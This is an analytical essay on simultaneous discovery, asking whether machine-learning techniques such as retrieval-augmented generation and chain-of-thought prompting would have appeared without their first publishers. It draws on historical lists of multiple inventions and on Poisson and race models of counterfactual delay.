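# Simultaneous discovery in machine learning, and whether techniques would arrive without their first publishers

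## The claim that a technique would arrive anyway

Simultaneous discovery happens when two or more teams make the same discovery at about the same time without learning it from each other. Machine learning has produced many apparent cases. In February 2020 researchers at Google published REALM, a language model that looks up passages of Wikipedia before it answers a question. In May 2020 researchers at Facebook published retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system with the same central idea. REALM extracts its answer from a passage it has found, while RAG generates new text.

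People infer from such pairs that one contributor's decision to abstain changes very little, since the world would have had the technique about three months later if the Google team had done nothing. Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, gives the older version in *How common is independent discovery?*, in which someone else would have found relativity if Einstein had died in childhood. He does not accept that famous pairs establish this. They prove that several people can reach the same idea, but not how often this happens, because the lists of pairs do not come from a survey of all ideas, including those that only one person had.

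### The techniques

A language model is a program that predicts which piece of text is likely to come next. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing by adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. It then writes an answer by predicting one piece after another. The text a user supplies is called the prompt.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component finds passages in a document collection that match a question, and a language model receives them with the question and uses them to produce its answer. Developers can add new facts by changing the collection, without retraining the model.

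Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The prompt can do this with worked examples or an instruction such as "let's think step by step". The model predicts each piece of text from everything before it, so it can use the written steps when it produces the answer.

In tool use, a language model calls an outside program, such as a search engine, a calculator or a code interpreter. The model writes a request, other software carries it out, and the result goes into the model's input.

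In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, each outcome gets a score, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. DeepMind's MuZero system reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi this way, without studying human games. A language model trained with rewards for written steps that end in a correct answer is called a reasoning model.

### Where people use the argument

The inference matters most to people who build AI tools for reasoning and research in the hope of making AI development go better. Ought, a non-profit laboratory, built the research assistant Elicit with that aim. Its 2022 essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* breaks question answering into small tasks, each of which people demonstrate or correct: turning the question into web searches, pulling relevant extracts from the results, and condensing them into a summary. Ought wanted help with questions whose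 outcomes nobody can check for years, such as long-range forecasts, policy decisions and research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend. But a company can use the same steps to build a better commercial assistant or a program that does AI research.

This raises the objection that these builders also speed up AI capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, including dangerous things. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* sets out this objection at length on the forum LessWrong. AI systems do alignment research badly for many of the same reasons that they do ordinary AI research badly. They weigh evidence and handle messy concepts poorly, and they become unreliable where no answer key exists. Fixing these faults for one purpose probably fixes them for the other. Faster progress then leaves less time for slow work, such as campaigning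 for a pause or developing ways to verify how much computing power a developer is using.

The post's main example is chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt "Let's think step by step" looked like a harmless way to get an existing model to reflect more carefully, yet it worked across many kinds of task and, according to the post, led to reasoning models. If so, a modest technique can have large effects. That alone is not evidence that the first publisher mattered, since another team might have found the technique a month later, and reasoning models might then have followed about a month late.

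The bluntest statement of the claim that a technique would arrive anyway comes from an opponent. In February 2023 the AI safety company Conjecture published *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, which rejects the argument that pushing capabilities matters little "if others are likely to do the same or similar work shortly after". Conjecture held that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned artificial general intelligence should demand far stronger evidence before speeding up public progress. This is a point about the burden of proof, and it leaves open whether such evidence exists. Even if others would soon do the same work, that would make the harm small without giving a reason to do the work.

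Advocates of building such tools make a more guarded claim. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that market forces will to some extent deliver valuable applications soon after they become feasible, and that nobody is likely to bring a key application forward by decades. Developers may be able to speed up the most obviously profitable applications by a few weeks or months, and those that are harder to envision or less profitable by many months or even years. So how soon an application would arrive anyway depends on demand.

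Forethought's claim is about applications, such as forecasting or negotiation tools, and it applies only partly to techniques. A technique like retrieval serves many applications, so more teams have a reason to look for it. That should shorten the wait for a second discoverer, but any delay also holds up everything that depends on the technique.

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) grants that if some developers drop an innovation, others may develop it instead, but does not treat this as a general excuse. It also considers how a new project can speed up AI progress by adding to excitement and investment, or slow it by drawing talented people away from other AI work. For applications remote from core AI research, Forethought expects the net effect to be very small. Where the effect is larger, it would weigh the benefit of having the application earlier against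 the benefit of having more time to prepare.

Ought's answer, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2022, rested on different grounds. It conceded that Elicit might make a "non-zero contribution to ML capabilities", but said it would be surprising if the contribution were large compared with that of organisations pursuing capabilities directly. It added that a tool useful enough to greatly speed up capabilities would also greatly help safety research. Because this argument is about relative size, it could hold even if nobody else would ever have built Elicit. It could fail if a small laboratory published an idea that the large ones then adopted. Some people base decisions on such answers. When Ought took questions from the public that August, one reader asked whether it would be better to slow research down, and wrote that the matter would heavily influence their own life choices.

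Critics also argue from inevitability. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* predicts that the missing reasoning abilities will probably come by default, either as models grow or because AI companies train for good research judgement, and concludes that safety researchers need not supply them. If a builder dismisses a technique's harm because others would have built it anyway, the same reasoning dismisses its benefit. The post also argues that it is hard to maintain at once that conceptual reasoning is easy to improve, that it overlaps with capabilities, and that AI companies have already found all the easy gains.

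One response to the claim that a technique would arrive anyway is to choose work that others neglect. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) recommends problems that more computing power will not solve by default and that industry has little incentive to work on. In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, Gooen (2025) argues that software for high-level strategic judgement is such a problem, because few people pay for accuracy and the most popular commentators are better at marketing than at analysis. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* adds that developers could already make several such applications very useful but have not. Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, from an October 2025 talk, also treats the timing as an open question.

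A feasible technique can evidently go unbuilt, which is a problem for the simple claim that techniques are inevitable. It is also a problem for the people who build one, because the more neglected the work is, the more responsible they are for its consequences, including any acceleration of AI in general.

### Three claims in one phrase

"It would arrive anyway" runs together three claims, which need different evidence.

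An independent second discovery of a technique comes close to showing that someone else would have found it without its first publisher. Showing this for techniques in general requires counting how many had a second discoverer, out of all techniques and not only the famous ones. Techniques with only one known discoverer are hard to interpret. As Clancy points out, the people best able to rediscover a result usually learn that it exists and turn to something else, because the credit goes to whoever was first. The lack of a second discoverer may mean that nobody else would have had the idea, or only that nobody else had a reason to keep working on it.

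*They would find it soon.* Testing this claim requires dates and a decision about how soon is soon enough. Forethought argues that even short shifts in timing can matter during rapid progress, because they can reverse the order in which a dangerous capability and the protection against it appear. The historical record also makes rivals look closer than they were. Suppose ten teams each publish a different technique. For three of these, a rival was a few months from finishing and publishes as well. For the other seven, the nearest rival would have needed years, reads the paper and never starts. The record then contains three pairs, all with short gaps, and a historian who averages them will conclude that rivals are typically a few months behind.

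The claim that a second team would have found a technique even if the first had never published requires that the second team took nothing essential from the first, whether from a paper, code, a talk or a demonstration. Suppose one team publishes in January and another in April. If the April team had a complete draft in December, it would have found the technique by itself. If it began work in February, after reading the January paper, its speed is evidence of how fast people can copy and extend a published idea, but almost no evidence of whether the team would have found the idea without that paper. Periods when secrecy or war stopped publication offer a more direct test, although an unpublished result can still influence other teams. For example, a company that sells a product while hiding the method still shows its rivals that what the product does is possible.

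Any of these may be true without the others. A technique might be certain to turn up eventually, but twenty years later. Rivals might be only weeks behind because they are reading one another's papers. Someone deciding whether to abstain from a line of work needs to know whether others would find the technique both soon and without that person's help, and a pair of publication dates cannot establish both.

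### Definitions and checks of independence

A *multiple*, in the sociologist Robert Merton's term, is a discovery that two or more teams made independently. A *singleton* is a discovery that only one person or team is known to have made. A rival may have abandoned the same work after being *scooped*, or anticipated in print, and left no trace. Whether a discovery counts as a multiple also depends on how broadly it is described. REALM and RAG are candidates for a multiple if the discovery is "a language model with a search component", but not if it is "a search component trained together with a model that writes free text", which describes RAG but not REALM.

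*Independence* means that neither team learned the idea from the other. Independent teams can share earlier sources, but an account of their work has to state them. A *shared precursor* is an earlier paper, model, dataset or tool on which all the discoverers of a multiple relied. The REALM and RAG teams both built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. If only the REALM project had been cancelled, the Facebook team would still have had BERT. If the REALM team's members had never existed, the Facebook team might not have had BERT, because two of those members, Kenton Lee and Ming-Wei Chang, were also among BERT's four authors. Any claim about a missing contributor therefore has to specify who is missing and from what date.

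The *counterfactual delay* is how much later a technique would have become available if a given contributor had not produced it. Nobody can observe this delay directly, but historians can observe the time between the first and second independent publications, called the *observed gap*, except for singletons, which have no second publication. If the second team would have worked at the same pace regardless, the delay cannot exceed the gap. It may be shorter, because a third team that gave up might otherwise have carried on and finished sooner. If news of the first paper hurried the second team into print, the delay could be longer than the gap.

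Four checks help to decide whether a pair of papers was independent:

- **Dates of first drafts.** Preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, record the day of each version, and conference deadlines or code logs sometimes push the date back further. A team with a full draft before its rival's paper came out did not get the idea from that paper, though it could have heard it in a talk or a conversation.
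- **Who cites whom.** A citation proves that the authors knew of the other work when they finished writing, not when they had the idea. The RAG paper cites REALM, which is what one would expect both from a team that borrowed and from a team that was nearly done. The label "concurrent work" is the authors' own testimony, and a missing citation is weak evidence of ignorance.
- **Staff who moved.** Employees, interns and co-authors carry unpublished ideas between organisations. Author lists, affiliations and acknowledgements reveal some of these links, and private conversations mostly stay hidden.
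- **Shared precursors.** When several teams publish the same technique soon after one model or dataset appears, that release may explain the timing. The teams can be fully independent of one another and still all depend on it, so five such papers are not five separate signs that the technique was inevitable. Had the release come a year later, all five might have come a year later with it.

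## Historical lists of simultaneous discoveries

People were listing pairs of simultaneous discoveries, comparable to REALM and RAG, long before machine learning existed. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, dated the first short lists to at least 150 years before his own time. Several people had independently observed that discoveries come in multiples, and Merton named Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among them.

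The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the classic list in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). It contains nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, and Heleo, an online magazine, quotes their remark that it "could be extended considerably by further research". They explained these cases by both ability and cultural preparation, meaning the knowledge, tools and materials that earlier people had left behind. Any large population contains talented people in every generation, so talent alone cannot explain why two men were developing telephones in the 1870s but nobody was in the 1770s, when people knew far less about electricity. Ogburn developed the argument in his book *Social Change*, and Allport (1924), in a review also titled *Social Change*, summarised it as the view that existing culture makes inventions both possible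 and inevitable.

The steamboat fits this account well. Once steam engines worked, putting one in a boat was an obvious aim, and *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley, 2011) cites a history that names eight steamboat inventors, of whom Robert Fulton is the most famous. But the argument applies to the person who combines the parts, and to whoever supplied the steam engine only if someone else would have supplied it too. It also gives no estimate of how long the parts would be available before anyone combined them.

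### Merton on discoveries with one discoverer

A list of multiples doesn't show how to interpret singletons, the discoveries with only one known discoverer. Merton addressed them in his 1961 paper *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, drawing on about 260 multiples (published counts of his cases differ slightly). *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post from the University of Turku, quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, many apparent singletons are multiples whose other discoverers were scooped.

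Part of Merton's evidence came from Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English scientist, who left many discoveries that remained unknown after his death and that other people made again. This is better evidence than a pair of papers because Cavendish's work had no influence on the later scientists. A historian can also check how many of the results in a dead scientist's notebooks were later found by somebody else, which gives a proportion and not just a collection of striking cases.

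Merton also argued from scientists' concern for priority. Brooke, a historian of science writing in the *London Review of Books*, explains that scientists would hardly worry so much about being first unless they expected somebody else to get there. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber identified more than 150 occasions on which Sigmund Freud showed an interest in priority, although Freud's biographer had said the subject bored him. This concern is evidence of what scientists expect, and they know their rivals fairly well. But they may still be wrong about how close those rivals are, and they probably worry most in crowded fields, where multiples are most common anyway.

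The hypothesis is hard to test as a general claim. If every multiple supports it and every singleton counts as a multiple that somebody interrupted, no ordinary publication record could be evidence against it. It is also little help in predicting when a discovery would be made. Merton quotes a fantasy of Freud's in which science ignores him all his life and then, some decades later, somebody else "infallibly" discovers the same things.

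By 1963 Merton himself was writing that a discovery is inevitable only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions", because historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. When two people solve a problem, the published record looks the same whether two or fifty were working on it. If only those two were, the problem was probably easy, and either would have solved it without the other. If fifty were, success was rare, and a field of three people might have waited a long time for a solution. Merton concluded that if a funding agency supports only one team to avoid wasteful duplication, a discovery everyone took for granted may not arrive.

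He also denied that multiples make all but one of their discoverers superfluous. A discovery can affect other scientists' work only once it reaches them, and many published results have gone unnoticed until somebody found them again. A second or third independent discovery makes a result more likely to be noticed and helps confirm that it is true. So a team can still lead others to use a technique sooner, even if a rival has already published it. For the same reason, the date of a forgotten first paper is a poor guide to when a technique became available.

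Merton thought it a mistake to choose between a theory in which great scientists cause all basic advances and one in which they are dispensable. He saw a genius as someone whose discoveries would eventually have been made anyway, but by many different people. Losing such a person would delay many discoveries, some briefly and some for a long time. A prolific contributor could therefore matter a good deal even if, for each discovery, someone else was close to making it.

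### Potter's count of major inventions

Clancy's objection that famous pairs do not give a rate applies to both of these lists. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, tried to find a rate for inventions. He started with Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and kept those from 1800 to 1970, because earlier inventions have gaps in their documentation and historians may not yet have dealt properly with later ones. This left about 190 inventions, and for each he looked for other people who had worked on the same thing.

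He sorted the parallel work he found into three categories. Multiple descriptions are cases where somebody else described the basic idea, including a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for something like a transistor in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs filed its own, though he probably never built one and almost certainly couldn't have made it work with the materials of his day. Multiple serious efforts are cases where others tried to make the invention by a plausible route. Wilhelm Ostwald tried to synthesise ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts, as Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch later did, but he failed. Multiple successes or near-successes are cases where more than one inventor had something that worked or came close, as with the light bulbs of Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan.

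Potter found parallel work of some kind for 105 of the 190 inventions (about 55%) and none for about 85. For 72 inventions, or about 38% of the 190, there were parallel successes or near-successes. For the other 33 with parallel work, other people had the idea or made a serious attempt, but nobody else came close to a working version. The overall rate of parallel work differed little between electrical, chemical, mechanical, electronic and medical inventions. It also changed little between 1800 and 1970, although parallel successes may have become somewhat rarer in the twentieth century.

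He suggests two reasons why the figures are so high. The first is that a new possibility gives many people the same idea. Once electricity was understood a little, inventors began trying to use it to send signals, produce motion and make light. The second is that important problems attract many people, who then draw on the same materials and methods. Corrosion was expensive, and according to an account Potter quotes, seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another.

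The intervals between parallel efforts vary widely, but all of the following count as multiple inventions. Reinhold Rüdenberg invented the electron microscope a year after a team at the Technical University of Berlin. Francisco Salvá proposed an electric telegraph in 1804, and Samuel Morse began work on his in 1832, apparently without knowing of the earlier attempts. Between 1786 and 1831, people in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaping machine.

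Potter's rates are also far higher than those Clancy draws from broader studies, and Potter thinks his choice of inventions explains part of the difference. He looked only at inventions that changed history, which tend to solve problems many people were already working on. He could not easily include minor inventions, because hardly anyone documents the failed attempts at them. His rates of 55% and 38% are therefore poor estimates for an ordinary paper or patent. They are a fairer comparison for techniques as prominent as chain-of-thought prompting, if people already recognised the problem as important. Potter notes that his sample includes some inventions whose importance became clear only later, such as electrical induction, and that the rate is still high with them included. But he did not calculate a separate rate for them, and he calls this weak evidence.

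### What counts as the same discovery

Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, drew a much stronger conclusion than Potter. He wrote that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that two or more inventors independently developed almost all of them at nearly the same time. His subject was patent law. A patent is supposed to reward an invention that others in the field would not have made, so if nearly every invention has a second inventor, patent offices should grant very few patents. He gave several reasons to expect inventors to arrive at the same thing together. Many people respond to the same new demand, or to the same fall in the price of a component such as a battery. They also build on the same previous step, and physics allows only certain solutions. He thought the exceptions often come from accidents, which would make sense, because rivals are not looking for those results.

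His evidence does not support "almost all". He relies on Ogburn and Thomas for the claim that inventors are rarely the only ones to have an idea, and Clancy's objection applies to their list too. He also cites a finding that between 90% and 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather than copiers. That figure covers only disputes, which do not arise over an invention that nobody else makes.

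In Lemley's case histories, the number of inventors also depends on how broadly each invention is defined. He says that James Watt contributed a particular implementation of the steam engine and not the concept, and that Edison found a bamboo fibre that worked better as a filament in a lamp William Sawyer and Albon Man had developed. The steam engine and the electric lamp each had many inventors, but Watt's design and Edison's filament may each have had only one. John Howells and Ron Katznelson published a critique of Lemley's history, and a central disagreement is whether inventors who worked on the same problem had really produced the same invention. Lemley can answer that much of an idea's value comes from the refinements that various people add later. But then a person who supplies the decisive refinement may be harder to replace than the person who had the idea.

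In 1983 the economist Don Patinkin proposed a stricter test, which counted a discovery only if it was part of each author's "central message", the main point the author was trying to establish. Passing remarks and implications that only later readers noticed did not count. By this test he denied that the Polish economist Michał Kalecki and the Swedish economists of the Stockholm School had independently arrived at John Maynard Keynes's theory. A case in Merton's notes shows why such a test is needed. Freud credited the writer Josef Popper-Lynkeus with independently discovering, in a story, the essential part of Freud's theory of dreams. The two may well have had the same idea, but that does not mean Popper-Lynkeus would have founded psychoanalysis.

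Potter's looser rule is defensible for a different purpose. He counts Lilienfeld's 1926 patent because it helps show whether somebody else would have had the idea for the transistor, though he does not think Lilienfeld deserves credit alongside its inventors at Bell Labs. A person judging the effect of abstention has to ask whether others would have had the idea and whether any of them would have made it work. Patinkin's test is better suited to the second question.

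Historians had credited several people with discovering the conservation of energy in the 1840s, among them Julius Robert Mayer, James Joule and Hermann von Helmholtz, and it became one of the most famous examples of simultaneous discovery. The historian of science Yehuda Elkana argued that they had asked different questions and reached different answers, which only later looked like one discovery. If he is right, each may have supplied a piece that the others lacked, and losing one of them could have delayed the general principle, even though the lists credit several people with it.

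Some researchers judge whether papers are similar by how later scientists use them, rather than by reading them. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that had independently replaced the same earlier reference in later authors' citations. They take this as a sign that the papers serve the same purpose, and conclude that breakthroughs emerge as multiples, though the distribution of their sizes does not fit the probability model usually associated with Merton. Their test has the advantage of applying one rule to every paper, but two papers can replace the same predecessor while contributing different things. A researcher explains in INSEAD Knowledge that even among "paper twins", pairs of papers that scientists regularly credit together, some are more alike than others.

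For the question of abstention, it makes sense to describe a discovery by the features that determine its consequences. Two papers that use different prompts to get models to write out intermediate steps are duplicates for this purpose if writing out the steps improves reasoning whichever prompt is used, but not if only one of the methods works well enough for other people to adopt it.

### Copies and races

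Some pairs fail as examples simply because one inventor copied the other. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways of vulcanising rubber, but Hancock apparently began only after obtaining a sample of Goodyear's rubber and working out how it was made. He could start from the product alone, without a paper or patent from Goodyear. Nicolas Appert and Peter Durand both appear in the history of preserved food, but Durand seems only to have patented Appert's process in England.

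Potter tried to exclude copies but often could not be sure. For example, Werner von Siemens had access to a publication that featured Fyodor Pirotsky's work on electric trams, and apparently nobody knows whether he used it. Potter generally counted two efforts as independent if the historical literature described them that way, and he did not exclude an inventor merely for having been aware of others. Both choices tend to raise his count, but the result is fairly robust. If a quarter of his 72 parallel successes turned out to be copies, 54 would remain, or 28% of the inventions he examined.

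Conversation leaves even less of a trace than a borrowed sample. In 1884 Freud was experimenting with cocaine and supposed that many others might be doing the same. He suggested that his friend Leopold Königstein, an eye specialist, test whether the drug could numb the eye. He had also talked about cocaine to another friend, Carl Koller, who made the decisive experiments. Königstein then claimed a share of the credit. By Freud's account, both men had heard about the drug from him, though a historian reading only the publications might see several researchers converging independently on local anaesthesia. Freud also believed that careful investigation of an apparently original idea tends to uncover a source its author has long forgotten. In such cases, even an honest claim of independence can be mistaken.

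Rivals can affect one another without borrowing ideas. Lemley suggests that patents may do some good by starting races, in which inventors work faster because they fear a competitor will finish first. Elisha Gray filed at the patent office within hours of Alexander Graham Bell, but if Gray was racing, he might have taken much longer without a competitor. The first inventor can also slow the others down. Lemley says that the Wright brothers' patent suits held back better aeroplanes by other builders for more than a decade, so some of the later progress might have come sooner without the Wrights.

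## What probability models infer from simultaneous discoveries

Lists of simultaneous discoveries don't show how many potential discoveries were never made, and few records show how close other researchers were when someone published first. Probability models estimate both from the discoveries that did happen, but their estimates depend on assumptions that the lists alone cannot confirm.

### Discovery as a matter of chance

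Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, suggested a model in which simultaneous discoveries come about by chance. Imagine a stock of potential discoveries, meaning everything that people could find in some period with the knowledge and tools they have. Researchers make many attempts, and each attempt has a small chance of hitting any particular discovery. If all the discoveries are equally easy and the attempts do not affect one another, the number of hits on each discovery follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of rare, unconnected events. The chance of exactly k hits is

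e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

where m is the mean number of hits per discovery, e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! counts as 1).

A mean of 1 gives as many hits as there are potential discoveries, but some discoveries get several hits and others get none. For 1,000 potential discoveries the formula gives these numbers:

| Discoverers | None | One | Two | Three | Four or more |
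|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discoveries | 368 | 368 | 184 | 61 | 19 |

Of 1,000 potential discoveries, about 368 (37%) are never made, 368 (37%) are made by one researcher, and 264 (26%) are made by two or more. Multiples are therefore 42% of the 632 discoveries that are made. A historian who knew of only those 632 would see many duplicates and might well conclude that discoveries are inevitable, even though more than a third of the potential ones were never made.

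A real list leaves out the discoveries that nobody made, so the mean number of discoverers per discovery, m, has to be estimated from the multiples. In a Poisson distribution, the number of discoveries with three discoverers divided by the number with two equals m ÷ 3. If a list has a third as many triplets as doublets, m is 1, and the Poisson formula then gives the number of discoveries that nobody made.

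The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reports in *Abstracts 1-199*, a page summarizing his own papers, that the Poisson distribution predicts almost all the variation in the number of discoverers per multiple on Merton's list and on Ogburn and Thomas's list. He concluded in 1978 that historians may have missed many multiples, especially those with few discoverers, and that a large proportion of potential discoveries fail altogether. In his view, this made scientific and technical progress largely indeterminate. A year later, he used 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors to compare three explanations: chance, individual genius and the zeitgeist (the intellectual climate of a period). Chance did best, followed by the zeitgeist.

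*Convergence*, a chapter of Kevin Kelly's book *What Technology Wants* (2010), draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same curve. It takes Simonton's result as a sign that discoverers are close to interchangeable, as they would be if discoveries were inevitable. But even if discoverers are interchangeable, many discoveries might never be made, just as a lottery whose players all have the same odds can leave many prizes unclaimed.

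The model also predicts how many discoveries would be lost without one person. Suppose ten equally productive people make all the attempts and one drops out. The mean falls from 1 to 0.9, and the number of discoveries that nobody makes rises from 368 to about 407. The missing person would have made about 95 discoveries, of which the other nine people still make 56 and miss 39. With thousands of contributors instead of ten, the world would still lose about 37% of what any one of them found, because that is the chance that nobody else makes a given discovery. So even where a quarter of all potential discoveries are multiples, the chance model does not imply that abstention changes little. The model covers only a single period, so it cannot show how long the losses would last.

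### Objections to the chance model

In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected that discoverers do affect one another. According to Simonton, they proposed a "negative contagious" Poisson model, in which each success makes another less likely because news spreads and people stop looking for what somebody has already found. They based the model on a zeitgeist theory that emphasised communication between scientists.

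Simonton replied in 1986 that the simple Poisson model is the special case of the contagion model in which contagion is zero, and that the contagion in the historical data is too small to matter. Both models give nearly the same predictions, including a chance of more than one third that nobody makes a given discovery. He added that the contagion effect was slightly above zero in his own list, Merton's, and Ogburn and Thomas's. Taken literally, these estimates mean that one discovery made another a little more likely, the opposite of what Brannigan and Wanner's theory requires.

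This is a good reply to their particular model, but it does not prove that rivals carry on after hearing the news. If some discoveries are much easier than others, the easy ones collect many discoverers, and the list looks as if one success made others more likely. That effect could hide a real tendency for news to stop rivals, since the two have opposite effects on the figures. *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings* (Greenwood and Yule, 1920) studies repeated attacks of disease and repeated accidents, where the same ambiguity arises. A worker who has had three accidents may have been accident-prone from the start, or the first accident may have made the others more likely, and the count alone does not distinguish the two. Hanley and Bhatnagar (2022) note that textbooks seldom mention how hard it is to apply the Poisson distribution to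 counts of human activity.

A more serious weakness is that models can produce the same distribution of discoverers among the multiples but different numbers of discoveries that nobody made. Simonton's six simulations did so, although all started from the same chance mechanism. They added complications such as communication of successes and failures and differences in the probability of success. A good fit to a list of multiples is therefore weak support for the figure of 37%.

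Unequal discovery rates can make that figure badly wrong. Suppose that half of the 1,000 potential discoveries are hard, with a mean of 0.2 hits each, and half are easy, with a mean of 1.8. The overall mean is still 1, and researchers make 277 of the discoveries more than once, close to the earlier 264, but they now miss 492 instead of 368. The easy half supplies 97% of the multiples. A historian who fitted a single Poisson distribution to the multiples, using the ratio of triplets to doublets, would get a mean of about 1.7 and infer that nobody had found 18% of the potential discoveries, when the true share is 49%.

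A list of simultaneous discoveries is mostly evidence about easy discoveries, so anyone who generalizes from it to harder ones will overestimate how many would arrive without their first publishers. Real lists probably have this problem, since Li and colleagues found more discoveries with many discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts, even in Merton's and Simonton's own data.

### A race between teams

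Estimating a delay requires a model that includes time. Suppose n teams are looking for the same technique, and each has a discovery rate r, a constant chance of success per month. The chance that a given team has not succeeded after t months is e^(−rt). If the teams are independent, the chance that none of them has succeeded is the product of n such terms, or e^(−nrt). This formula also describes a single team with rate nr, so the average wait for the first success is 1 ÷ (nr) months.

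Suppose four teams would each need 24 months on average to produce a technique alone. With all four working on it, the technique arrives after 6 months on average. With three, the average is 24 ÷ 3, or 8 months, so losing one team delays the technique by 2 months.

That average combines two outcomes. In three races out of four, one of the other teams wins and the absence makes no difference. In the fourth, the missing team would have won, and the other three need another 8 months on average after the day it would have finished. Their earlier work doesn't shorten this wait, because a constant rate means that a team is no closer to success after a year of work than it was at the start. The average loss is therefore a quarter of 8 months, or 2 months.

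| Teams | Average wait with all teams | Average wait with one missing | Average loss | Loss if the missing team would have won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 4 | 6 months | 8 months | 2 months | 8 months |
| 10 | 2.4 months | 2.7 months | 0.3 months | 2.7 months |

Removing one team delays the discovery by an average of 1 ÷ (n(n − 1)r), where n is the number of teams and r is the rate at which each team makes the discovery. This delay shrinks quickly as teams join, because each extra team makes the removed team less likely to have been first and shortens the wait for another team if it would have been.

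The average loss is the relevant figure for a team deciding whether to enter a race, because it does not know whether it will win. If the team has already published first and wants to know what difference that made, the relevant figure is in the last column. The two figures differ by a factor equal to the number of teams. Someone who says that a famous first paper saved only a couple of months, because four groups were working on the problem, has mistakenly used the average loss.

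### Why the gap between two papers misleads

Under the race model, it seems historians could easily measure delay by averaging the gaps between first and second discoveries, if every rival kept working after the first success. In the example with four teams, the gap would average 8 months, exactly the delay if the winner were missing.

Researchers usually stop pursuing a discovery once a rival publishes it. According to *Convergence*, anyone who reaches it later counts as confirming it, because they cannot prove they worked independently. Historians can therefore recognise a second discovery only if it was made before its discoverer heard of the first.

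Let D be the true mean delay, meaning the average time the remaining teams would have needed after the winner finished. Let w be the time the news takes to reach them, and suppose that they all stop when it does. A second discovery then appears in the record only if it happens within w. The chance of that is 1 − e^(−w/D), and the mean gap among the pairs that do appear is D − w ÷ (e^(w/D) − 1). With a window of three months, the results are:

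| True mean delay | Techniques with a visible twin | Mean gap between twins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 63% | 1.3 months |
| 24 months | 12% | 1.5 months |
| 120 months | 2% | 1.5 months |

The true delay in the last row is forty times that in the first, but the mean gaps differ by only about a week. When rivals are years behind, the few who succeed within three months are spread almost evenly over those months, so their average gap is close to half the window. The mean gap therefore depends mostly on how fast news travels, which sets the length of the window.

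A historian can learn far more from the share of techniques that have twins. If p is that share and w is the window, the time rivals take to hear the news and stop, then the estimated mean delay is −w ÷ ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. If 30% of techniques had twins and the window was three months, the mean delay would be a little over 8 months. The estimate is proportional to the window, so if rivals took six months instead, the same 30% would imply a delay of nearly 17 months. The calculation also needs a count of the techniques without twins, which a list of famous pairs does not contain.

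The time between two independent publications of a technique can still limit the estimate of how much later it would have arrived without the first, but it doesn't help estimate the delay for techniques whose rivals never published.

*Convergence* reports that the gap between the first and last discoveries in a multiple has been shrinking over the centuries, and that an announcement could once take ten years to reach the last researcher. Faster news could explain the shrinking gap even if rivals were no closer to one another. Suppose that researchers who hadn't heard of a discovery always took 24 months on average to repeat it. If news took ten years to spread, nearly every discovery would be a multiple, and the mean gap would be about 23 months. If news took three months, the mean gap would be 1.5 months. But faster news alone would also have made multiples rarer, and the chapter says that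 they have become more common. If so, discovery rates must have risen as well, or the records have improved.

### Discovery rates that change over time

The computer scientist Richard Lipton (2011) applied this kind of model to mathematical proofs in *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two’s?*, using a version by his colleague Ken Regan. If rivals would produce an average of half a proof per decade and news takes three months to spread, the chance of a twin is about 1.2%. They also made a cruder estimate for prominent theorems. They allowed a full year for news to spread and looked at five famous pairs of proofs, which came an average of about 27 years after somebody clearly posed the problem. Rounding this to 25 years, they estimated that one prominent theorem in 25, or 4%, should have a twin.

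Lipton was still puzzled, because twins seemed more common than that in the fields he knew best. The choice of examples does not explain the shortfall, because problems with twins are probably easier than average, and using them should have made the predicted share too high.

Several readers blamed the assumption that a theorem never becomes easier to prove. Andy Parrish argued that each landmark result makes the next discovery more likely, so the rate rises over time. The mathematician Timothy Gowers made much the same point about the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, which became far more approachable after Richard Hamilton's work, although only one person solved it. On this view, a problem that stays open for 50 years may be nearly impossible for the first 48 and feasible in the last two. Averaging the chance of a proof over all 50 years makes simultaneous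 discoveries look like astonishing coincidences.

Another reader gave the extreme example of the HOMFLY polynomial, a formula that helps tell knots apart. In the autumn of 1984, a mathematics journal received four announcements of its discovery within a few days. The editors judged that the four groups had worked completely independently, but all were inspired by earlier work by Vaughan Jones. According to the reader, mathematicians could easily have found the polynomial in the 1960s. Losing any one of the four groups would thus have delayed the discovery very little, while losing Jones might have delayed it by years. A model that assigns each group a constant rate of discovery cannot represent this, because it ignores the groups' shared reliance on Jones's work.

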